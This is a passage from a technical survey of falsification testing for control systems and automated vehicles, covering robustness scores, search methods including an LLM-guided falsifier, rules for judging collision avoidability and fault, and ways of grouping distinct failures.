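Adding the two parts of an "or" lets both affect the score. For the AT6a runs, the sums are 55 and 40, which is the right order. But an extra 100 rpm still counts as much as an extra 100 units of speed, and Zhang and colleagues point out that scores built from sums and products still have the scale problem. A plain sum can also give the wrong verdict. A run that peaks at 3005 rpm and a speed of 45 has parts of 5 and −10, which add up to −5, a failing score, even though the run passes. Ramezani and colleagues describe one solution, which is to store the true-or-false verdict and the number separately in a pair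 called a valued Boolean.

Smoothing replaces the maximum of a and b with a function that stays close to it but responds to both. A common choice is

(1/k) ln(e^(ka) + e^(kb))

where a larger k follows the true maximum more closely. With k = 1 and the unscaled AT6a values, the scores of the two runs differ only in about the twentieth decimal place, so smoothing achieves nothing until someone fixes the units. With the scaled values and k = 10, the scores are 0.101 and 0.039, and the search can tell the runs apart. The smoothed value is always somewhat too high, however. If both parts are −0.02, the run is a counterexample, but its smoothed score is about +0.05. A tester who smooths the score should therefore take the verdict from the original formula.

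Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues note that smoothed scores are well suited to gradient-based methods and controller design. They are less useful for falsification because a black-box simulator usually provides no gradient.

### Choosing which condition to pursue

Zhang and colleagues search on one condition at a time instead of combining the conditions' robustness values. They treat the choice of condition as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide plays between trying out slot machines with unknown payouts and using the best one so far. Each machine is one condition of the formula, and playing it means running a hill-climbing search on that condition. The payout is how far the search has lowered the condition's robustness, relative to its earlier values. A drop of 500 rpm and a drop of 5 in speed can therefore give similar payouts.

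The method handles requirements of the form "always (A and B)" and "always (A or B)". An "and" fails when either condition is false, but an "or" fails only when both are false at the same moment, which needs a more complicated version of the algorithm. In the experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the results. The method also did better than Breach, a well-known falsification tool, on benchmarks where scale causes little trouble. However, it uses some simulations on conditions that don't help find a failure, because the algorithm has to try a condition to learn its reward.

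ForeSee, a tool in the competition, applies a related idea to the whole structure of a formula. It selects a sequence of sub-formulas to score numerically and treats the others as simply true or false, so it never has to compare rpm with speed. A tree search learns which sequences are productive. On AT6a and its two sister requirements, AT6b and AT6c, ForeSee needed an average of 108, 252 and 149 simulations, against 157, 472 and 327 for random sampling. The consistent gap across all three is better evidence than the AT6a result alone. On CC1, which has only one condition and so no other score to mask, ForeSee needed 38.8 simulations and random sampling needed 16.4.

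### Hand-written guidance

An engineer who knows the system can often describe what a failure would look like. ATheNA uses this knowledge through a weighted average:

score = w × robustness + (1 − w) × hand-written score

For AT6a, the hand-written score favours inputs with an average throttle near 45 percent and little braking, which is a sensible way to gain speed without revving the engine. The weight on the robustness score, w, is 0.6 for this requirement. Across the 2026 benchmarks, w ranges from 0.0 to 0.8, and the ATheNA team set it according to their confidence in each of the two scores. For the gear requirements AT51 and AT54 they chose 0.0, which removes robustness from the search.

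ATheNA's results are mixed. It needed fewer simulations on average than random sampling on all three AT6 requirements, although it found no counterexample in one of the ten trials on AT6b. On the pacemaker, it reported a counterexample in all ten trials, while random sampling did so in six. But a poor hand-written score can evidently be worse than no guidance. On AT51 and AT54, where the hand-written score alone guided the search, ATheNA needed 85.9 and 119 simulations under the fixed input format, while random sampling needed only 20.5 and 47.9.

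The team wrote these functions by reverse-engineering each model. Khandait and colleagues say so openly, and the competition permits it, but it limits what the results show about black-box testing, because someone testing a supplier's sealed controller could not look inside it to work out that 45 percent throttle is promising. A hand-written score also steers the search towards the failure its author had in mind. This makes the search less likely to find other, unexpected ways the controller can break the requirement, which are often the failures engineers most want to know about.

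### Rewarding each step

Most of these tools choose a whole input, simulate it and receive one number at the end. CRLFal builds the input piece by piece with reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning that uses trial, error and reward. After each piece, it examines the partial trajectory and computes how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation of the formula. This contribution is the reward for that step. (The computation guides the search. Explaining a failure after finding it is a separate task.)

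With an "always" requirement, for example, the ordinary score of a partial run is the lowest margin so far. If the margin was 2 at second 3 and has since stayed between 5 and 10, the score remains 2 however the margin changes within that range. A learner that receives only this score can't tell which of its actions during that time were useful. A separate reward for each moment gives it feedback on those actions.

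CRLFal had a budget of 100 simulations per trial, compared with 1,500 for most of the other tools. It falsified all ten automatic-transmission requirements in every trial, taking between 13 and about 53 simulations on average. On CC4, a difficult requirement for the line of five cars, it succeeded in eight of ten trials with a mean of 43.6 simulations, while random sampling never succeeded. These are the strongest results of any remedy that still relies mainly on the formula. However, CRLFal is more complicated, because it has to train two neural networks and recompute a reward at every step, and it needs a simulator that supplies partial trajectories during the run. The team submitted no results under the fixed format for several other systems, including the fuel controller and the pacemaker, so it is unclear how far the advantage extends.

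### Language models that read the signal names

A numerical optimiser treats AT1, which limits speed to 120, as a function of ten unlabelled numbers. Anyone who knows that seven of them are throttle settings and three are brake settings would try full throttle first. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool, LLM-Falsifier, gives that information to a large language model. The prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs with their scores. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

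The prompt also contains the critical time of each run, the moment that determined its robustness. For AT1, this is when the car was fastest within the time window. In a nested formula such as "at every moment in the first 10 seconds, x reaches at least 0 between 1 and 3 seconds later", the worst starting point for the outer operator might be second 2, while the value of x that determines the robustness occurs at second 3. The tool reports second 3 and the signal values at that moment. A smoothed score would be hard to use in this design because it no longer depends on a single moment.

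LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 ARCH-COMP specifications, including two ties. The ranking compares success rate first, then the average number of simulations, using the other tools' results from the 2025 competition. On six specifications, LLM-Falsifier's first proposed input was a counterexample in every run. It needed 3.3 simulations on average to falsify AT6a, compared with 7.4 for the best 2025 tool and 74.4 for random sampling. These figures apply to the competition's flexible input format, so they are not directly comparable with the table above. LLM-Falsifier stopped after 100 simulations, while the other tools could use 1,500, and this lower limit may have reduced its success rate on the harder requirements.

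In an ablation with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, the researchers added the information to the prompt one piece at a time and found what made the difference.

| Information in the prompt | AT1 | AT6a | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and scores only | 25.2 (9 of 10) | 42.6 (7 of 10) | 12.0 (10 of 10) |
| + formula and signal names | 1.4 (10 of 10) | 33.9 (9 of 10) | 59.0 (5 of 10) |
| + output values over time | 1.4 (10 of 10) | 15.3 (10 of 10) | 49.5 (4 of 10) |
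| + critical time | 1.2 (10 of 10) | 9.7 (10 of 10) | 29.0 (7 of 10) |

Each cell gives the mean number of simulations in the successful trials, followed by the success rate. For AT1, the names were nearly enough. For AT6a, where two conditions compete, the model needed the output values, which contain the information that the maximum discards. GLLMPro's result fits this pattern. Its prompt includes the formula, the interface and past scores, but not the signals, and its 30.7 simulations on AT6a are close to the 33.9 in the second row, although the model and the input format were different.

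The extra information made the search worse on CC5, a requirement with several nested conditions about the gaps between cars. LLM-Falsifier also found no counterexample for four of the 21 specifications, even with gpt-5-mini, the larger model from the main comparison. Two of these were the gear requirements AT51 and AT54, where the score stays at fixed levels. Random sampling, which had a much larger budget, occasionally solved both. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest telling the model how engine speed determines the gear, which would again require knowledge of the system's internals.

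Running fewer simulations doesn't always save time. Each step on the transmission benchmark took 81.8 seconds with gpt-5-mini, so the method is useful mainly when simulations are slow or expensive. The benchmarks' signals also have helpful names such as "throttle" and "brake", and some of the benchmarks have been public for over a decade, so a model could have learned something about them in training. That hardly matters for AT1, where full throttle is the obvious input, but an unpublished system with signals named "u1" and "u2" would be a stricter test.

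### Searching without robustness

If the score is unreliable, the search can ignore it. Ernst and Fejlek's Output Space Exploration aims to make the system behave in as many different ways as possible. It picks a random target, such as a speed of 90 at second 12, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, randomly changes that run's input and simulates the result. A run that behaved unlike all the others is the closest one to many targets, so the method often picks such runs to change. Some targets consist of two or three points, which helps with requirements that a run can break only by, for example, speeding up, slowing down and speeding up again. The method uses the requirement's formula only to check finished runs.

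A single search can therefore test any number of requirements. On 40 transmission requirements with ten trials each, Output Space Exploration found counterexamples in 385 of 400 cases, and the best robustness optimiser, simple hill climbing, found them in 382. On 18 requirements for the line of cars, Output Space Exploration succeeded in 175 of 180 cases and hill climbing in 129. Output Space Exploration shared 10,000 simulations among all the requirements for a system, while hill climbing had up to 2,500 for each one. Hill climbing stopped whenever it succeeded, so its total effort was fairly similar, at about 12,700 simulations for the transmission and 15,600 for the cars. A tester with only one requirement to check may do better with a few hundred simulations of hill climbing.

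Random sampling that favours simple inputs, such as long stretches at full or zero throttle, is an even simpler method and did just as well on the cars, finding 179 of 180. On the transmission it found 359, compared with 237 for uniform random sampling. This suggests that many benchmark failures have simple causes, and that any new method should have to beat this baseline as well as the uniform one.

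The tester must choose which outputs to cover. For the transmission, Ernst and Fejlek covered only speed, after trying several options on the same benchmarks. With single-point targets, covering speed led to 376 successes, while covering only the gear led to 339. Results were also noticeably worse when the targets involved five or more numbers, so the method would probably work poorly for outputs such as camera images.

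Meta-planning, the method of Elimelech and colleagues, searches over environments instead. It treats each simulated test as a point in a space, defined by where the obstacles are on the track and what the car saw and did. Moving some of the obstacles and simulating again produces a new point. Algorithms that plan a robot's path through a room can then plan a path from a harmless test to a failing one. The method also saves time by reusing parts of earlier simulations. If the car's sensor would not have detected the moved obstacle until second 20, the simulator can keep the first 20 seconds of the old run and redo only the rest.

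Elimelech and colleagues searched for placements of three obstacles that made a neural-network driver fail, with 20 attempts per method on each of three tracks. On the longest track, uniform sampling needed an average of 240 tests, Bayesian optimisation (which builds a statistical model of the score) needed 156, and the best version of meta-planning needed 110. Because it reused old runs, that version simulated about a third as many control steps as uniform sampling.

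Meta-planning can work with only a pass-or-fail check, but that version did less well. It needed 195 tests on the longest track, and on the shortest it needed 117 where uniform sampling needed 84. The best versions also used a hand-written score, the car's smallest distance from an obstacle or the edge of the track. That score is easier to write than a full robustness function, but it doesn't measure whether the car reaches the end of the track, which is also required. A car that stops in the middle of an empty stretch would fail the check, but the distance score would not lead the search to it. The check also counts every collision as a failure, even if no driver could have steered round the obstacles.

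## Excluding failures the system could not have avoided

"No collision" is the obvious first requirement for a simulated car, and a simulator can check it reliably, but it also counts collisions the car could not have avoided. The tester controls the other vehicles and can make them crash into almost any car, however well it drives. For example, a lorry that swerves from one metre away will hit even a perfectly driven car. Such a run violates the requirement without revealing a fault that engineers could fix.

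### A worked example

Say the tested car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when another car moves into its lane at 12 metres per second and holds that speed. The tester chooses the gap between them. The tested car closes the gap at 8 metres per second until it reacts. It then brakes at 6 m/s² and uses up another 8²/(2 × 6) = 5.3 metres before the two speeds match. The smallest gap that avoids a collision is therefore

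gap = 8 × reaction time + 5.3

A reference driver is a model of a competent driver that testers use to judge whether a collision was avoidable. It might react in 0.75 seconds, in which case it needs 11.3 metres to stop, 6 to react and 5.3 to brake. If the tested car takes 1.5 seconds to react, it needs 17.3 metres. The table shows what happens when the tester spreads the gaps evenly between 2 and 40 metres.

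| Gap | Tested car | Reference driver | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11.3 m | Collides | Collides | 24.6% |
| 11.3 to 17.3 m | Collides | Avoids the collision | 15.8% |
| 17.3 to 40 m | Avoids the collision | Avoids the collision | 59.6% |

About 40 percent of the runs end in a collision, and the reference driver could not have avoided about 61 percent of those collisions. Only the collisions in the middle row are evidence of the slow reaction.

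A guided search can do worse than this even spread. The smallest distance during a run falls as the tester shrinks the gap, so a search that minimises distance tries ever closer cut-ins. If it takes small steps and stops at the first collision, it will stop just below 17.3 metres, which is a useful result. With larger steps it can skip the useful band, and the score can't guide it back because every collision scores zero.

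Testers sometimes break that tie by favouring harder or earlier impacts, which makes the problem worse. When the gap is below 12 metres, the tested car hits at the full 8 metres per second because it has not yet begun to brake. At 93 percent of those gaps, the reference driver could not avoid a collision either. The earliest collision happens at the 2-metre gap, after a quarter of a second.

Something like this may have happened in an experiment in *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), which compared three tools that look for collisions between a simulated car and two other vehicles on a multi-lane road. One tool, PAFOT, uses a genetic algorithm whose score favours small distances and short times to collision. It found the most collisions per simulated hour, but its results varied widely between runs. Ghazal and colleagues suggest that in some runs PAFOT had converged on placing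 a vehicle right beside the tested car, which produced bursts of almost immediate crashes.

### Preferring likely disturbances

Adaptive Stress Testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure. Researchers have used it on aircraft collision avoidance systems and on cars. It trains a reinforcement learning program to choose a disturbance at each time step. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, give its reward, which has three cases:

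| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The system fails | 0 |
| Time runs out without a failure | −α − βf(s) |
| Any other step | A term proportional to log p(a), minus an optional hint ηh(s) |

Here p(a) is the probability of the disturbance a in real use, and α is a constant penalty for ending without a failure. The optional term f(s) ranks the runs that passed, for example by how far the car stayed from others. The logarithm of a probability is zero for a certain event and more negative for a rarer one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the steps are independent and the hint is left out, the rewards in a failing run add up to a measure of how likely the whole sequence was. The best-scoring run is then the most likely failure. (Later versions also reward failures unlike those already found.)

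Suppose that the gaps real drivers leave when they cut in follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 metres and a standard deviation of 8 metres. A gap just under 17.3 metres is then about 40 times as likely as a gap of 2 metres. AST would therefore rank the collision at the larger gap higher, even though the reference driver would have avoided it.

For searches that score whole runs, Corso and colleagues give a cost function with the same aim. It equals the ordinary cost c(x) if the run passes and −p(x) if it fails, which avoids the false failures that the combined objective c(x) − λp(x) can produce.

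Likelihood is only a rough substitute for avoidability, though. AST returns the most likely failure, regardless of who caused it. If engineers repaired the tested car so that it reacted in 0.75 seconds, AST would return a cut-in at just under 11.3 metres, which the reference driver could not have avoided either. AST also gives low priority to rare disturbances, some of which may expose serious defects.

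AST also needs a probability for every disturbance. For continuous quantities, testers often use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from the average relative to the usual spread. Discrete choices are harder to assign probabilities to. In Du and Driggs-Campbell's highway test, the search program gave each of the eight nearest cars one of five commands at every step, such as "brake" or "change lane left". That makes 390,625 combinations per step, and real drivers' choices depend on one another. Du and Driggs-Campbell left out the probabilities and used a reward based on human labels of danger.

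### Making the other drivers behave

Another approach is to stop the other drivers from behaving outrageously. Corso and colleagues describe work by Qin and others in 2019 that penalised disturbances for breaking a set of constraints, which can make the other cars follow traffic law. In its simplest form, the cost becomes

c(x) + μv(x)

where v(x) measures the violations by other road users and μ is the weight on them. If μ is too small, the search will accept a few violations in exchange for a crash. If it is very large, the search will never try a speeding driver, although a car on a real road will meet plenty of them.

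Traffic law also leaves the cut-in unsettled. The other driver is not speeding, and a rule against cutting in too closely needs a definition of "too closely". Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, provides one. The Stanford AI Lab describes it as a translation of common-sense driving rules, such as not rear-ending anyone, into mathematical statements. Its safe following distance is

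d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at w. The response time of the rear car is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car may brake as hard as B.

With v = 20, w = 12, ρ = 0.75, a = 0, b = 6 and B = 8, the distance is 15 + 33.3 − 9 = 39.3 metres. This is more than three times the 11.3 metres in the example, because RSS allows for the front car braking hard at any moment.

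A tester could guide the search with the actual distance minus d. This margin turns negative well before a crash, so it is informative even in many runs that end safely. But in a cut-in it turns negative at once, through no fault of the tested car, so the tester also has to record which vehicle made the distance unsafe. The run is a failure if the tested car closed the gap, for example by following too fast, but the other driver is responsible if they closed it by changing lanes. Under this rule, the other driver is responsible for every collision in the example, since each collision begins with a gap far below 39.3 metres. That may well be a fair judgement of the lane change, but the tester would miss the slow reaction completely.

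Researchers have also used RSS to assess behaviour without requiring a crash. A literature review, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), describes a method whose reward function uses RSS to direct the search towards improper behaviour by the tested vehicle. Du and Driggs-Campbell used RSS after the search to measure the proportion of unsafe states in each failing run.

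### Rules for deciding fault

A tester can instead classify each collision after it happens. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, use a rule derived from nuPlan, a large dataset and benchmark for driving software. It depends on the positions and movements of the vehicles at the moment of contact:

| Situation at contact | Is the tested car at fault? |
|---|---|
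| Tested car is stationary (below 0.1 m/s) | No |
| Other vehicle is stationary | Yes |
| Other vehicle is ahead, and the gap is closing faster than 0.5 m/s | Yes |
| Other vehicle is behind | Only if the tested car was changing lanes |
| Contact from the side | Only if the tested car was changing lanes |

"Ahead" means within a 60-degree cone in front of the tested car, and "behind" means within a 30-degree sector behind it. A lane change requires the car to overlap at least two lanes and to drift sideways by more than 0.3 metres, because either condition alone could give false results on curved or narrow roads. Contact with a pedestrian or cyclist always counts against the tested car.

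This rule is easy to apply, needs no second simulation, and gives the right verdict in the earlier example of a car that reverses into a stationary one. It works badly for the cut-in, because a fraction of a second can change the verdict. The tested car is not at fault if the other car strikes its side while still moving across, but it is at fault if the other car is already fully in the lane ahead and the gap is closing, even if that gap was only 2 metres.

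How testers use the verdict also matters. Distelzweig and colleagues give a car a score of zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Every collision ends the run, including those caused by others, so a car hit from behind before it reaches the goal also scores zero. Only the separate at-fault collision rate shows that the car was blameless.

The literature review mentions a simpler option, which is to design scenarios where only the tested car can cause a crash. In one method it covers, the only possible collision is the tested car running into the vehicle ahead. This removes the need to assign fault, but the method can't find other kinds of collision.

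### Re-running the scenario with a different driver

The most direct way to find out whether a collision was avoidable is to repeat the run with a different controller. The tester exposes the tested system M and its replacement M′ to the same disturbances x, and counts the failure only if M violates the requirement and M′ satisfies it. M′ can be a reference driver, or the same software with a shorter reaction time or earlier braking. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) uses two avoidability checks, one specific to the planner (the software that chooses the car's path) and one generic. The literature review also describes a method that constructs a controller to show that a critical scenario was avoidable.

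In the cut-in example, this comparison separates the top two rows of the table, which neither RSS nor the nuPlan rule did. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the tested car must avoid it too, so runs in which the reference driver crashes pass vacuously. These make up 24.6 percent of all runs in the example, and the tested car fails in 21 percent of the rest.

The search also needs guidance in the vacuous region. Giving all those runs the same high cost would leave the cost function flat there, so it is better to score them by how many metres the reference driver fell short. The search can then return to gaps of at least 11.3 metres. One method in the literature review deliberately searches near this boundary, using a cost function that favours collisions the car could almost have avoided.

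When the scenario is re-run, a replacement controller M′ with advance information about the cut-in could change lanes beforehand and make nearly any crash look avoidable, so M′ should react only to what a driver could have seen. If the other drivers respond to the tested car, replacing its controller also changes their behaviour, and the second run may not contain the same cut-in. Finding one M′ that avoids the crash is good evidence that the crash was avoidable, but failing to find one may only mean that the tester tried the wrong replacements.

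Some researchers use a quick calculation instead of a second run. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to hazards, counts a collision as unavoidable if constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the car's recorded path would not prevent it. This criterion doesn't depend on the model under test, and it includes no reaction time, so it is a far stricter standard than the reference driver. In the cut-in example, instant braking at 8 m/s² needs a gap of only 4 metres to avoid a collision, and the unavoidable share of the collisions drops from 61 to 13 percent.

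Ghazal and colleagues examine the last two seconds before the impact. They call the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5

where v is the car's speed. They chose these numbers themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault. The formula has an odd consequence. A stationary car needs only 1.5 metres of clear road ahead, so if another vehicle hits it from behind at an empty junction, the collision counts as avoidable.

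*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) instead counts a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the LiDAR (a laser sensor) detect the other road user in at least 90 percent of the 60 frames (3 seconds) before impact. This rule is sensible when a building hides a cyclist. But if "detect" refers to the car's own perception software, the rule also excludes collisions in which the software misses a cyclist in plain view, which are among the failures a tester would most want to see.

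### The reference driver in UN regulations

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies the same idea to systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid any other collision if it can do so safely without causing another.

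The regulation proposes simulating a skilled and attentive human driver to decide what is preventable, as de Gelder and Op den Camp explain in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024). It provides two driver models for three types of motorway event, according to the European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. The choice of model can matter a lot. In the cut-in example, a reference driver who took 1 second to react instead of 0.75 would need 13.3 metres, and the unavoidable share of the collisions would rise from 61 to 74 percent.

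A broader set of rules now covers fully automated driving. It consists of two parallel texts, which Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for the new framework on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The legal position of the two texts differs:

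- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26.** The forum's vote formally establishes a regulation of this type, as the US road safety agency explains in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Each participating country must then decide how to bring it into national law.
- **UN Regulation No. 185.** This text was still awaiting adoption in early December 2026. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do so, which means the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

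UN News (2026) reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. Testers have little help in turning this standard into a number. The draft global regulation, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no quantitative performance requirements.

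Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach, or a combination, with no presumption that any of these is better. Manufacturers would have to explain their choice, so a tester who picks a reaction time of 0.75 seconds would have to justify it.

### How many of the collisions were the tested car's fault

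Few of the studies report both the total number of collisions and the number that the tested car caused or could have avoided. Ghazal and colleagues report both for all three of their tools, using the stopping-distance rule above. They tested the car at a target speed of 60 mph and then at about 48 mph.

| Tool and speed | Collisions per 100 scenarios | Share labelled avoidable | Avoidable collisions per 100 scenarios |
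|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene, 60 mph | 52.4 | 23.6% | 12.4 |
| PAFOT, 60 mph | 77.7 | 30.9% | 24.0 |
| Teach-to-Crash, 60 mph | 91.1 | 39.8% | 36.7 |
| ChatScene, 48 mph | 75.7 | 78.7% | 59.5 |
| PAFOT, 48 mph | 80.5 | 30.8% | 24.7 |
| Teach-to-Crash, 48 mph | 90.5 | 80.3% | 72.5 |

At 60 mph, well over half of the collisions each tool found were unavoidable by this measure. At 48 mph, PAFOT found slightly more collisions than ChatScene but fewer than half as many avoidable ones, so counting only avoidable collisions reverses their ranking. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the 39.8 percent figure has a standard deviation of 18 points across ten runs and the rule can label a collision avoidable when the tested car was standing still.

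The lower speed also reduces the clear distance that the rule requires from about 57 to 37 metres, which probably explains some of the increase for ChatScene and Teach-to-Crash. PAFOT's share stayed the same, perhaps because a tool that places cars right beside the tested car leaves little room at either speed.

*AETHER* (2026) measures fault instead of avoidability and compares two kinds of simulated traffic. In log replay, the other cars repeat movements recorded on real roads without responding to the tested car, while in reactive traffic they respond to it. Across 656 pairs of runs with four planners, the rate of collisions that were not the tested car's fault was 28 percentage points lower in reactive traffic. The rate of at-fault collisions was 4 points higher, but the uncertainty range included zero.

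Under replay, 98 percent of the 200 not-at-fault collisions with vehicles were rear-end collisions. They probably happened because the tested car drove more slowly than the human driver it had replaced, and the recorded car behind did not react. These collisions are mostly artifacts of the simulation, but a tester who counted every collision would blame them on the planner.

Fault rates can also depend on the surrounding traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a planner by having it drive among copies of itself. Its at-fault collision rate was close to zero among those copies, but about ten times higher among cars that followed a standard rule-based traffic model. A low at-fault rate in one kind of traffic is therefore weak evidence of how the car would do in another.

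### Objections to judging by fault

People in a car can be badly hurt in a crash that someone else caused. A car that often brakes sharply for no reason will cause other drivers to hit it from behind. Under the nuPlan rule, none of those collisions is its fault, so a search that looks only for at-fault collisions can miss the braking. *AETHER* checked for this and found that the tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before impact in only 6 percent of the not-at-fault collisions, which makes abrupt braking an unlikely explanation for most of them. Testers should run a similar check before excluding rear-end collisions.

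A fault rule can also hide poor defensive driving, because it usually covers only the last few moments before the crash. In the cut-in example, the calculation begins when the other car enters the lane. That car may have been drifting towards the lane marking for several seconds, and a careful driver would have slowed down. If the tested car had slowed from 20 to 16 metres per second beforehand, it would have needed a gap of only 7.3 metres, even with its slow reaction, and the share of runs with a collision would have fallen from 40 to 14 percent. Slowing down would have prevented about 43 percent of the collisions that looked unavoidable.

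Regulation 157 covers this separately by requiring "anticipatory behaviour", for example when other vehicles cut in. A tester can do something similar by starting the reference driver several seconds earlier, but that driver must then anticipate, which is much harder to model than braking after a fixed delay.

Unavoidable collisions can still reveal defects. With a gap of 10 metres, the reference driver and the tested car both hit the other car, but the reference driver does so at a closing speed of 4 metres per second and the tested car at 8. The draft UN regulation requires a system to try to reduce the severity of a collision that it cannot avoid. A tester can therefore keep these runs and apply a second criterion, for example that the impact speed must not exceed the reference driver's.

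Finally, a human reference driver sets the standard at human level. A computer that reacted in 0.2 seconds would need a gap of only 6.9 metres. If testers ignore every collision at gaps below 11.3 metres, they will never find out whether the car could have outperformed a person there, and outperforming people is one of the main reasons for building it.

One solution is to use two standards: what a human reference driver could avoid, and what an instant reaction with braking at 8 m/s² could avoid. In the cut-in example, the human reference driver could have avoided 39 percent of the collisions, and these are the clearest faults. Another 48 percent were avoidable only under the second standard, so they show how much room there is for improvement. The remaining 13 percent were unavoidable even then, at least by braking.

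## Telling failures apart and finding different kinds

Even when a search returns only avoidable failures, hundreds of them can come from one defect. In the cut-in example, a tester who tries gaps at 10-centimetre intervals gets about 60 avoidable collisions between 11.3 and 17.3 metres, and fixing the slow reaction would eliminate them all. Another tester might find only two failures, a late reaction to a cut-in and a cyclist missed at dusk, and learn more from them. A count of failures therefore means little without a criterion for when two failures are the same.

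### Why a single score keeps leading to the same failure

A single score does not steer a search away from a failure it has already found. Small changes to a counterexample usually produce more counterexamples, while reaching an unrelated failure may require going through many harmless runs with worse scores. Restarting from random points helps only if enough of them lead to different failures. If 95 percent of starting points lead to the cut-in collision and 5 percent to the cyclist failure, the chance that 20 restarts all end in the cut-in is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

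*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) describes this loss of diversity as a critical problem for methods that look for the most severe or most likely failure, such as basic Adaptive Stress Testing. It also affects repairs, because a controller retrained on counterexamples that over-represent one case overfits to that case.

### Labels for what went wrong

The easiest way to label a failure is by the requirement the run broke, because the verdict already contains it. But a "no collision" requirement puts every crash into one type. A single swerve can also break a lane rule, a comfort limit and the collision rule within a second, and counting those separately turns one event into three failures. Treating each combination of broken requirements as its own type gives up to 31 types from five requirements, and some of these may differ only in whether the car also touched a lane marking.

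*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) extends the pass-or-fail "status" check to return 1 for success and a different negative number for each type of failure. For a car on a track with obstacles, the check returns −i if the car crashes on or close to obstacle i.

These numbers are labels and can't guide a search. Hitting obstacle 5 is no worse than hitting obstacle 2, so a search that minimised the status would look for crashes into the highest-numbered obstacle. The labels also apply only within one scene, since obstacle 3 on one track is unrelated to obstacle 3 on another. That is fine for Yaacov and colleagues, who compare a crash with altered versions of the same scene, but a tester can't tally the labels across many scenes. Even within a scene, −3 covers both a car that never detected obstacle 3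 and one that detected it but steered the wrong way. A single fault, such as always turning too wide, can also get several labels, one for each obstacle the car clips.

Broader categories mean the same thing in different scenes. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* uses five: collisions with objects beyond the road, collisions with pedestrians, and frontal, side and rear collisions with other vehicles. Its tool, Foresee (unrelated to the ForeSee falsifier), looks for near misses in runs that passed. It takes a few seconds around each one, changes the model or steering of the nearest road user, and simulates that stretch again.

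The main comparison used two driving systems, with 10-second stretches and up to four near misses per run. Foresee produced 122 collisions on average. Choosing the stretches at random produced 53, and choosing them with SelfOracle, a predictor that flags unusual camera images, produced 88. These totals don't measure variety, because Foresee makes four altered copies of each stretch and counts every collision. The 122 collisions could come from as few as 31 near misses.

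The five categories apply equally to all three ways of choosing stretches, so they don't favour Foresee, but they are coarse. On four other maps, 181 of the 291 failures Foresee found were side collisions and only 10 were frontal. One of the tool's two alterations gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle, which probably explains part of that imbalance. Under a fault rule, some of these side collisions may be the other driver's fault.

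A coarse category is sometimes the right one. In a test of Apollo, an industrial driving system, 21 of 30 failures were collisions with objects such as walls, poles and benches. In most of the failures, another vehicle encroached on the lane, Apollo swerved sharply, and the car began to wobble and drifted off the road. Labelling failures by the exact object hit would have split this pattern into several types.

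Testers can also sort failures by manoeuvre, such as following another vehicle, turning left or changing lanes. Engineers then know roughly which part of the software to examine. But late braking can cause a crash during any of these manoeuvres, and a left turn can go wrong because the car misjudged an oncoming lorry or because it missed a pedestrian on the crossing. Testers need to run further tests to separate the causes of similar crashes.

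### Distances and learned embeddings

A tester can measure how far apart two failures are and treat close ones as the same, without naming types in advance. One simple measure is the distance between the car's positions in the two runs at each moment, averaged over time. This works badly when the timing differs. If a car drives at 20 metres per second and the same crash happens two seconds later in another run, the two trajectories are 40 metres apart for most of the way. Yet two runs in which the car passes a post on opposite sides may differ by only 3 metres. Aligning the trajectories in time before comparing them removes the 40-metre gap, but it also hides delays, and a delay may be the fault the tester is looking for.

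A neural network can provide a different kind of distance. It turns each image or run into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a clustering program can then group failures whose embeddings are close together. The groups depend on which similarities the network learned, and these may have little to do with the kind of failure.

Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, are a case in point. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to find changes that make a robot arm fail, such as a new table colour or dimmer light. The agent searches an embedding of camera images and short descriptions. For each pair of runs i and j, training adds a penalty based on the distance d between their embeddings:

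- d, if both runs succeeded or both failed
- max(0, m − d), if one succeeded and the other failed

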